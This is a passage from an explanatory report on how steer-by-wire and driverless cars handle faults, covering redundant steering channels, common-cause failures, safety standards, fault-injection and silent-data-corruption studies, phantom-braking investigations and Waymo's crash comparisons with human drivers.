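Naito emphasizes the power supply because if both supplies fail in a steer-by-wire car, the driver cannot steer at all. The Lexus guards against this with a capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it quickly. JTEKT's *Steer-by-Wire System and Backup Power Supply (Libuddy®) are installed in LEXUS RZ* states that after a power failure, the capacitor can supply enough electricity to get the car to the roadside.

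The capacitor can be small because it only has to power the steering for a short time. If the steering uses 300 watts on average and the car takes a minute to pull over, the capacitor must supply 5 watt-hours. A typical 12-volt car battery stores more than a hundred times as much.

### A taxi with no driver

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, lists similar backups for its cars. The steering has a second drive motor system with its own controllers and a separate power supply. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo’s Backup Systems*, either motor system can manage the steering if the other fails. The cars also have a full second braking system, two sets of motion sensors that check each other, and an independent power source for each critical driving system.

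The car also needs a backup for the computer that plans its path, because a backup steering motor would be of little use without steering commands. Waymo's list includes a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a more capable arrangement, in which two halves of the computer normally share the work and either can take over from the other.

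Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It has two batteries and backups for steering and braking. EVMagz reports that if a battery or power converter stops working, the taxi can pull over, turn on its hazard lights and open its doors.

These descriptions show that both companies have provided for a first fault. They do not include failure rates, so readers cannot tell from them how likely a second fault is before the car stops.

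### How often would two channels fail together?

Suppose each steering channel fails once in 100,000 hours of driving. If the car checks both channels before a one-hour trip and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the trip is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or once in 10 billion trips. Small changes in the assumptions make this figure much worse.

Suppose that 2 percent of the failures disable both channels at once, perhaps because the channels share a connector. The joint failure rate becomes 2 percent of 1 in 100,000 hours, or 2 in 10 million hours. That is 2,000 times the first figure, even though each channel is as reliable as before.

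A lack of checks also raises the risk of losing both channels. Suppose the channels fail independently, but the car checks neither for 1,000 hours and a failed channel gives no sign that it has failed. The chance that any one channel has failed by the end is about 1 percent, so the chance that both have is about 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000. That averages about 1 in 10 million per hour, but the risk is higher towards the end because one channel is more likely to have failed already.

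The table compares these results with the ISO 26262 target for random hardware faults at ASIL D, the strictest safety grade. The last column assumes 2,000 taxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 10 million hours a year.

| Assumption | Joint failures per hour of driving | Joint failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels, checked before every one-hour trip | 1 in 10 billion | One in 1,000 years |
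| As above, but 2 percent of failures disable both | 2 in 10 million | Two a year |
| Independent channels, unchecked for 1,000 hours | 1 in 10 million | One a year |
| Target for ASIL D | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | Fewer than one in 10 years |

With these hypothetical channels, a manufacturer could meet the target only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures disabled both. Checking the channels every 100 hours instead of every 1,000 would bring the failure rate from unnoticed faults down to the target, but any failures with a shared cause would then push the total above it. The target also covers only random hardware faults, so a car could meet it and still have a programming mistake that stops both channels.

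The same figures help to explain the limit on the Mercedes. Driving 15.2 miles at 54 mph takes 17 minutes. If one channel has failed, the chance that the other fails in that time is about 1 in 355,000. If the driver ignored the warning and drove for another 100 hours on one channel, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,000.

Test driving cannot confirm failure rates this low. Mercedes-Benz reports that its steer-by-wire system has completed more than a million kilometres of testing on benches, tracks and roads. At an average of 50 km/h, that is more than 20,000 hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a failure. The safety case for such a system therefore depends mainly on analysis of its parts, and on whether the analysts have found everything the channels share.

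### When one fault reaches both channels

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is an event that disables several supposedly independent parts together. Becker and colleagues recommend a dedicated analysis to look for such events, because adding more channels doesn't remove them.

Electric cars from Hyundai and Kia show how a power supply can become a common cause of failures. An electric car has a large high-voltage battery for the drive motor and a small 12-volt battery for nearly everything else. The small battery powers the control modules, the safety systems and the lights, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Hyundai Recalls IONIQ 5 & IONIQ 6 for Charging ICCU Electrical Defects* (2025). In these cars, an integrated charging control unit keeps it charged.

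In late 2024 the two companies recalled more than 208,000 cars because a transistor in the charging unit could be damaged and stop the 12-volt battery from charging, according to Fortune (2024). InsideEVs explains that when this battery runs flat, the car can suddenly lose drive power, even if the large battery is still charged.

These cars have a steering shaft, so a driver could still steer one to the side of the road. If a driverless car had two steering computers and two motors but only one such charging unit, a failure of that unit would leave both steering channels without power, even if the channels themselves had no fault.

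A second battery fed by its own converter removes this weakness, provided the two supplies are properly separated. If a short circuit in one supply can lower the voltage in the other, a single fault can still make both fail. Two identical converters may also contain the same weak type of transistor, and a single voltage surge could damage both.

A charging fault gives some warning. A full 12-volt battery that stores 720 watt-hours can run electronics that use 500 watts for almost an hour and a half, so a car that monitors the charging current could pull over long before the battery is flat. An old battery would last less time, and a break in the cable between the battery and the steering would give no warning.

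Hyundai had already recalled its cars for the same fault in March 2024. RecallDex's *Loss of Drive Power from Damaged Charging Unit* shows that a new recall, 24V-868, replaced that one and that cars already repaired also needed the new remedy. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V868* (2026) lists 132,509 of Hyundai's 145,642 cars, or 91 percent, as repaired by April 2026.

Separate channels can also fail together at their connectors. If both run through the same plug, water or corrosion can interrupt both. Two plugs mounted side by side are better, but their failures are still not independent, because both are exposed to the same vibration and damp and are the same age. A pothole that breaks contact in one worn plug may also break it in the other at the same instant.

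Two computers that run the same program on the same inputs are not independent, because they make the same mistake at the same moment. The Acura RDX's power steering shut off because of one wrong number. If a second channel had contained the same number, both would have calculated an excessive command in the same turn and shut down.

Mercedes and Nio use different processors and different software in the two steering channels to try to prevent both from failing together, according to MotorTrend. This protects against one programmer's mistake or a flaw in one chip, but less against a wrong specification, because two teams given the same incorrect requirement can each write a program that follows it. Two different programs also need twice the maintenance.

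A software update can introduce the same mistake into steering channels that previously worked well. An update as faulty as the one that stopped hybrid Jeeps in 2025 could disable both channels if both received it overnight.

To decide whether software is ready for a safety-relevant release, Zoox also adds up the predicted risk from its driving software, the vehicle and its fleet operations, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The prediction can include a common cause of failure only if someone has thought of it.

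### How an intermittent fault passes the check

The check before each trip detects only a channel that is dead at that moment. A worn connector may make good contact while the car is parked and lose contact only when the road shakes it. The channel then passes the check, and the car sets off with a backup that may not work when needed. A fault like this, present but undetected, is called a latent fault.

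Suppose the contact in the backup channel is broken for 1 percent of the driving time. The main channel fails once in 100,000 hours, as before, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is out at that moment. The car then loses both channels once in 10 million hours, which is ten times the ASIL D target rate, even if it has passed every check. More frequent checks while parked would not help, because the fault appears only when the car is moving.

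Checks during driving have a better chance of catching an intermittent fault. The two channels can compare their readings continuously, and the car can store each brief disagreement even when the signal recovers. It then has to decide whether to use a channel again after it has failed and now seems healthy. Using it again may mean relying on a bad connection later, but shutting it out removes the backup because of what may have been a single burst of electrical noise.

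*Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (ISO 19725:2026) sets conditions for returning to a less restricted state after a fault. Before the return, a test it calls a "positive diagnostic re-check" confirms that the previously detected fault is no longer present. But an intermittent fault is often absent when the car checks for it, so a clean re-check is weak evidence that the channel is sound.

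A count of past dropouts is more informative than the latest check. A car could accept one brief dropout but treat a third within a month as a failure, whatever that check shows. A taxi company can then take the car off the road that evening. The workshop may find nothing wrong, so the company has to be willing to replace parts that pass their tests.

### What the steer-by-wire standard requires

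The ISO steer-by-wire standard, published in May 2026, grades loss of steering as ASIL D even though it assumes that a driver is holding the wheel. Loss of power assist in an ordinary car is graded only ASIL B, because the driver can still steer through the shaft. Without a shaft, even an attentive driver can't steer if the system fails. Manufacturers that use steer-by-wire in cars with drivers must therefore solve much of the problem that driverless cars face.

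After a steering fault, the standard requires the system to isolate the faulty parts and keep steering, rather than switch off, until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. A car that slows gently from 100 km/h, at 2 metres per second per second, takes 12.5 seconds to reach that speed and travels about 190 metres, and its remaining channel has to work throughout.

If the car loses all ability to steer, it must brake itself to a standstill, provided its automatic braking still works. The standard does not leave this to the driver because experience suggests that drivers first turn the wheel further and may delay braking.

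ISO calls the standard's requirements necessary but not sufficient, and notes that nobody yet has experience of steer-by-wire in widespread use. The standard covers only manual driving and sets no requirements for software that steers. A driverless taxi could use the standard's rules on isolating faults and slowing down, but it would need another way to detect the warnings and choose a safe place to stop.

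### Rules in the UN system, China and the United States

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including most of Europe and Japan, approve a new model before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment and is the source of the 10 km/h threshold that ISO cites, permits steering without a mechanical link. Some versions of the Lexus RZ already come with steer-by-wire as standard in Britain (Lexus, 2026). After a steering fault, a car with only one steering channel could hardly give the ten seconds of notice in UN Regulation 157.

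China also allows cars without a steering shaft. MotorTrend reports that the Nio ET9's steering system has national safety certification. It also reports that Chinese rules now require a steering wheel with a continuous rim, so Mercedes cannot sell its open-topped design there. When Naito wrote in 2025, officials were still discussing revising China's steering standard, GB 17675, to deal with steer-by-wire.

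In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA has paid for detailed work on steer-by-wire, including *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues, 2018). The report sets out five safety goals and 81 requirements, but it states that it is not a standard or regulation, so manufacturers can choose whether to follow the requirements.

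Federal rules have hindered removing the driver's controls more than removing the steering shaft. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 taxis without steering wheels or pedals each year for two years, according to OECD's *Amazon's Zoox Receives First U.S. Approval for Paid Robotaxi Service* (2026). Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the decision also allowed Zoox to charge for rides.

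## What happens when the fault is in the sensors or computers that do the driving?

Most momentary faults in a car's sensors or driving computers have no noticeable effect, because fresh sensor data replace the bad value within a fraction of a second. Faults are dangerous when they last, or when they happen while the car has almost no room for error. In simulations, randomly placed errors hardly ever caused a crash, but errors that researchers had carefully selected often did. The best-documented problem on real roads is sudden braking for no visible reason, which may not require a fault, since software can misjudge a scene while every part is working.

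Driving software usually works in three stages. Perception turns sensor data into lane lines and a list of objects, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception relies heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that they learn from examples.

### A broken part, a programming error or a misjudgment?

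A car that brakes hard on an empty road may have a broken part or a programming error. It may also have neither and have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The braking feels the same to the driver in all three cases.

Misjudgments by the software can come and go, like faults caused by a loose connection. Suppose the car brakes when a neural network estimates the probability of an obstacle at 80 percent or more. The shadow of a bridge might score 79 percent on Monday and 81 percent on Tuesday, when the sun is slightly lower, so the car brakes only on Tuesday. Neural networks can also react strongly to changes in an image that a person would not notice. When a mechanic drives the same road an hour later, the network receives different images, so the car may behave normally.

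If the car saved its sensor data, engineers can play the recording through a healthy computer to narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Example | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor or plug | Camera images go missing | The recording itself has gaps |
| Faulty processor | The chip miscalculates a distance | The error disappears |
| Programming error | A wrong number, as in the Acura RDX | The error returns, unless it depends on timing |
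| Misjudged scene | A shadow looks like an obstacle | The error returns |

To tell a programming error from a misjudgment, engineers still have to compare what the program did with what its designers intended.

Two international standards divide these problems. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which include broken sensors, faulty processors and programming errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, such as low sun or an oddly shaped vehicle, and test for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 does not use the ASIL grades.

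If a network fails to detect a lorry because radiation has flipped a bit in one of its weights, the failure falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies if the cause is too few lorries in the training data. A second computer running the same network can help with the flipped bit but not with the gap in the training data.

### A dropped image, a shifted camera and a flipped bit

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why driving software tolerates most brief errors. The software recalculates the situation many times a second, so a wrong value has little time to affect the steering or brakes. It also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands. In many scenes, the car has enough space around it to recover from a mistake.

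At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres between images from a camera that takes ten a second. If one image is lost, the perception software can estimate where each object should be from its last position and speed, then correct the estimate with the next image. The software can also detect the gap easily, because images normally carry a time stamp. But if a loose plug interrupts the camera for a whole second, the car travels 28 metres on estimates that don't include a pedestrian who steps out during that second. The planning software then has to slow the car down or rely on another sensor.

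A drifting calibration is harder to detect. The software needs to know exactly which way the camera points to work out where an object is. If a knock turns the camera by half a degree, an object 100 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. Every image still arrives on time and every value looks reasonable, so the planning software may steer around another car's apparent position instead of its true one, and the control software will follow that plan accurately. New images don't help because they contain the same error. The software can catch the error by comparing the camera's view with another sensor's or with fixed features of the road.

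The effect of a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Computers often store a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a string of digits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth. Flipping the sign gives −0.5, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives a number with 39 digits.

The effect of an error also depends on where in the software it occurs. A wrong intermediate result in perception usually disappears with the next image, but a wrong weight affects every image until the computer reloads the network. A wrong steering command has fewer later checks that could catch it. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) flipped bits in driving software running on real computers of the type used in cars. Errors in control did the most harm, followed by errors in planning and then perception.

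### Random faults and carefully chosen ones

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system. Jha and colleagues injected faults into two driving systems, one from the chipmaker NVIDIA and one from the Chinese company Baidu, while each drove a simulated car. They counted it as a hazard if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

About 5,000 random faults, injected over several weeks, caused no hazards. If 1 in 1,000 such faults were hazardous in the scenarios tested, the chance of finding none would be less than 1 percent. In 2,400 of the tests, the faults corrupted calculations in the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. About 1.9 percent of these faults silently changed a driving command, and 7.35 percent made the software crash or freeze. A software crash or freeze is easy to detect, so a backup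 computer can take over.

To find the rare dangerous faults, the team built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a change in one part of the system affects the others. The team subtracted the distance the car needed to stop from the clear distance around it to get a safety margin, then searched for faults that would turn a positive margin negative. In one example, the car was travelling at about 120 km/h when another driver cut in, reducing the margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

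Testing all 98,400 possible faults on the researchers' list would have taken 615 days. The model picked out 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards in the simulator. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes, so random tests could easily miss them. However, the chosen faults set values such as the throttle to an extreme. The researchers did not estimate how often real hardware would do that, so the results show when a car is vulnerable but not how often it would crash.

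*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers flipped two bits at a time in the weights of its neural network, because ordinary error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. The simulated car started at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and then met a bend, a slowing or stopping vehicle, or a car cutting in.

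| Choice of bits | Moment of the fault | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% |
| Random | When the car was most vulnerable | 0% |
| Selected to do the most harm | Random | 80.5% |
| Selected to do the most harm | When the car was most vulnerable | 85.5% |

The timing of the fault mattered much less here than in the throttle example, because a corrupted weight stays in memory and can still cause harm if a dangerous situation arises later.

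For accidental faults, the random results are the better guide, because radiation is unlikely to hit the most harmful of the network's more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits. Error-correcting memory also usually detects a double flip even though it can't repair it, so a well-designed car could restart the network or switch to a backup. The results for selected bits show what an attacker might achieve, and why a car should not keep using memory with a known uncorrectable error.

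Missing camera images impaired driving more than random bit flips did. Yuan and Kurdahi report how often a driving system with separate perception, planning and control completed three simulated tasks as more images went missing.

| Task | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
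| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Overtaking suffered most because the car has to track several moving vehicles and time its manoeuvre. A simpler system, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering, completed 84.6 percent of sharp turns when a tenth of its images were missing. Both were research systems, so a production car might do better or worse.

The percentage of lost images also doesn't show whether the losses are scattered or consecutive. If each image has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance that any given five in a row are all missing is 1 in 100,000, whereas a plug that loses contact for half a second drops five in a row every time.

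Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to reduce the work of preparing such tests by having a language model write them, which they estimate cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. The three tasks ranked in the same order in the generated tests as in the handmade ones. But with 10 percent of images missing, the car completed 62 percent of its overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests, compared with 55 percent in the handmade ones, so a manufacturer that relied only on the generated tests would have been somewhat too optimistic. The same equipment can simulate a shifted camera, but Yuan and Kurdahi published no results for that fault.

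### Chips that miscalculate without an alarm

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result and nothing reports an error. The best measurements come from data centres, where companies run large numbers of similar chips. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1 in 1,000 of Google's chips has a manufacturing defect that causes silent data corruption. Across 11 types of computer, the rate ranged from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 540. In two of these types, the typical defective chip gave one wrong result in roughly 1,200 hours of testing.

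ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, checked the GPUs that train its language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and traces them to 13 faulty GPUs. This figure is not directly comparable with Google's because it covers errors during real work across all the chips, including healthy ones.

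These faults behave much like those caused by a worn connector. Lei and colleagues ran the same program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and it went wrong once. Some errors appeared only when the numbers in a calculation fell within a certain range. But every incident came from a lasting defect in the chip, so the faults were intermittent rather than transient.

These faults are also hard to reproduce. Google sends some of its defective chips back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, and the manufacturers find nothing wrong with 36 percent of them. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Error-correcting memory did not help, because the calculation went wrong before the memory stored the result.

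A quarter of the faults in ByteDance's GPUs appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and another 40 percent appeared only about a year later. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that intensive use gradually changes the chip's electrical resistance. A car may stay on the road for more than a decade, although a private car's computer runs for far fewer hours a day than a data-centre GPU.

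Checking for absurd results would catch few of these errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Only about 1 percent of the silent errors produced infinity or a value that was not a number. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit, so experiments that flip single bits do not fully reproduce the errors of a defective chip.

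Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for cars on the road. If Google's figures applied to a fleet of 2,000 taxis, each with one such chip and 5,000 hours of driving a year, two taxis would have a defective chip. Together they would produce about eight wrong results a year, most of which would probably do no harm. The number could be lower because car chips often go through stricter testing, or higher if the driving computer contains several large chips.

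A backup computer can take over only if the system detects the error. Duplicate calculations, as in the self-checking steering channels, could detect it, but Mitra and colleagues point out that extensive duplication takes a lot of energy, time and chip area in large processors.

A computer that stops working altogether is easier to notice. In January 2025 Tesla recalled about 239,000 vehicles over malfunctioning rear-view cameras, according to CBT News' *Tesla recalls 380K vehicles in U.S. over power steering assist issue*. The car's computer could short-circuit and stop displaying the camera image. A driver who sees a blank screen can look over a shoulder before reversing. A driverless car would need a second computer. Tesla's driver assistance uses the same computer as the display, so one failure could affect both.

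### Braking for no visible reason

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly on open roads, a problem owners call "phantom braking". It had 354 complaints at that point (NHTSA, 2022). By the time the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and the agency had 25,900 reports, or about one for every 27 cars. Nearly all the reports came from Tesla's own records. NHTSA had identified no crashes or injuries.

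According to NHTSA (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while cruise control or a more advanced assistance system was on. This deceleration ranges from about 1.5 m/s², similar to lifting off the accelerator in an electric car, to nearly 9 m/s², or full emergency braking. Drivers saw nothing in the lane ahead, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

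Shadows suggest a misjudged scene more than a broken part, but NHTSA did not name a cause. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software changes aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity had influenced the number of complaints, so the decline may overstate how much the software improved. NHTSA closed the case because the danger appeared low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

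The Honda cases look more serious. They concern automatic emergency braking, which can brake hard even when the driver has not switched on any assistance. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis. It covered around 3 million vehicles, with 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injuries (Carrier Management, 2024). The complaint rate, about one per 1,000 vehicles, is far lower than for the Teslas, but some of the events allegedly ended in collisions.

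Honda argued that some owners might not have understood the system's limitations. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. We would expect either response from dealers if the system sometimes misjudges a scene, because the parts pass their tests and the original scene is gone. An intermittent sensor fault would also fit these responses, so the complaints alone can't show which problem caused the braking.

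A second NHTSA engineering analysis, EA25002, covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. It opened with 475 reports, including three crashes and eight injuries.

Even very good software will sometimes brake falsely, because it makes so many decisions. A car that drives 400 hours a year and checks the road ten times a second makes 14.4 million checks a year. To brake falsely less than once a year, it must mistakenly detect an obstacle in fewer than one in 14.4 million checks. The software can wait to brake until it has detected an obstacle five times in a row, but this adds 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres. The car would still brake for a shadow that looks like an obstacle for a full second.

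US regulators are still deciding how well automatic emergency braking must work. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for more capable emergency braking on all new cars from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The agency also wants the systems to detect their own malfunctions and warn the driver. Such a warning would help if a radar were disconnected, but not if the system mistook a shadow for a car, because there would be no malfunction to detect.

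### Can different sensors check each other?

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) fail in different conditions. Low sun can dazzle a camera but does not affect radar. Radar measures distance and speed directly, but is often poor at distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge. Comparing the sensors' readings can therefore reveal errors that one sensor cannot detect alone, including those caused by a camera that has shifted on its mount.

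Two different programs can also check each other, even when they share sensors. The NVIDIA system that Jha and colleagues tested had one network for recognising objects and another that detected only free road. When the researchers removed an obstacle from the list of objects, the free-road network still showed that the space was occupied. Baidu's system had no such network and was more vulnerable to this kind of fault, but the two systems drove in different simulated scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

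The software needs a rule for when two sensors disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 100 and report a false obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000 hours |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | Twice in 1,000 hours |
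| Brake only if both report it | About 2 in 100 | Almost never |

No rule is best on both counts. Software can do better than these simple rules by giving more weight to whichever sensor suits the conditions, but only if it judges the conditions correctly. A third type of sensor can sometimes settle a disagreement by majority vote, as with the steering computers. But radar can't read a painted lane line or the colour of a traffic light, so for some decisions no other sensor can check the camera.

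The field evidence is also mixed. Tesla's false braking partly coincided with the removal of radar, which suggests the radar may have helped to reject false obstacles. But Tesla had to change its software at the same time, so the new software could equally be the cause. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002*, a listing of the CR-V and Accord case, includes both the camera and the radar among the components involved, so having two types of sensor evidently did not prevent the complaints.

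The table also assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated. Heavy spray, or snow packed over the front of the car, can degrade several sensors together. If each sensor misses a tenth of the obstacles that the other misses, a car that brakes when either one detects an obstacle will miss 1 in 1,000, ten times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

Another vehicle can also block the view of every sensor at once. In a fatal Tesla crash that Jha and colleagues describe, the car was following a vehicle that then changed lanes. Tesla's Autopilot had not detected a second vehicle hidden behind the first, and it accelerated towards the permitted speed. It detected the second vehicle too late to slow down. Another sensor at the front of the car would not have revealed the hidden vehicle any sooner. Keeping a longer distance, or waiting to accelerate until the road ahead was clearly empty, would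 have given the software more time.

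## Does the record of driverless cars answer the worry?

Waymo's record is good evidence that its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, whatever faults their electronics may have. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the record is too short to show whether they cause fewer deaths. It also excludes freeways and is little help in judging how safe the cars will be when they are ten years old.

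### The argument from ordinary cars

Carmakers have sold electric power steering for more than thirty years, and it does a narrow job with a few sensors and one motor. Yet in October 2026 Honda recalled 635,808 vehicles because their software could switch the steering assist off. Driving is far harder and needs far more software. If manufacturers can't get the simple system right, the argument goes, they shouldn't give software all of the driving, least of all in a car with nobody to turn the wheel when the assist fails and the steering gets heavy.

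The argument's strongest point is that manufacturers understand these failures poorly. NHTSA closed its investigation of the 2010 Ford Fusion without finding a root cause, and Honda took nine months to link the Acura RDX's failures to the driving mode. If a company can't explain a failure in a small system, it can hardly promise that it has found every dangerous fault in a large one.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, also argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes. The journalist David Zipper doubts the technology's benefits. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), he adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology proves less dangerous.

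Few specialists say that software should never drive. Philip Koopman, who testified against Toyota, is among the industry's most persistent critics, but he accepts in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that driverless cars will have some crashes.

The shutdown rate of a Honda is a poor guide to how often a Waymo loses its steering, because Waymo's cars have a second steering motor system and a second computer. They need these backups because they can't count on a driver to take over. A fault shared by the main and backup systems could still stop both.

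### The reply from total harm

The main reply is that total harm matters more than any one cause of it. Human drivers also fail without warning, when they fall asleep or look at a phone, and usually nobody can reproduce the lapse afterwards.

The old NHTSA crash survey assigned about 94 percent of crashes to drivers and 2 percent to vehicles. If software halved the crashes assigned to drivers, it would prevent 47 of every 100 crashes. Vehicle failures would have to cause 49 crashes instead of 2, roughly 24 times as many, to cancel out that benefit. Software also makes mistakes, so the assumption that it would halve drivers' crashes needs evidence.

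Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" human drivers' record. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo, the study found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm.

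Koopman considers lower total harm necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that automated cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He expects that people would reject this outcome, and thinks they would have good reason to.

A writer quoted by Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers* raises a different objection, that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Other road users never agreed to take part in a test, so this is a fair argument for strict supervision. It is a weaker argument against deployment once there is good evidence that the cars reduce injuries.

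Koopman's example is extreme, but software does tend to concentrate harm. A fleet running one program can repeat the same mistake at every school bus, while human drivers make different mistakes. A company should therefore fix a dangerous pattern even if its cars cause little harm overall.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a rule for companies that operate automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. The table shows Waymo's results through June 2026.

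| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row means Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car.

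The human figure depends on several choices. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller but still 74 percent.

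Waymo's taxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That can't explain much of the reduction in injuries, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag figures show the same reduction.

Koopman objects that it is unfair to compare a new car full of safety equipment with an average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites research by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a tougher test, but nobody has reliable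 mileage figures for such drivers.

The types of crash give more direct evidence about electronic faults. A car that loses its steering will often leave the road or hit something fixed, which counts as a single-vehicle crash. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, against 72 expected for human drivers. Even if failed electronics caused both, Waymo's cars were far less likely than human drivers to have this kind of crash.

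A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 expected, a much smaller reduction than for most other types of crash. Some of these crashes may involve unnecessary braking, but a taxi also can't do much about a distracted driver behind it.

The comparison leaves out some harm, such as the delay when a stopped taxi blocks a fire engine. It also leaves out crashes between other cars that swerve to avoid the taxi, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. Police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched, so the same rule applies to human drivers. But if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, the comparison would miss the difference.

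### What outsiders have found

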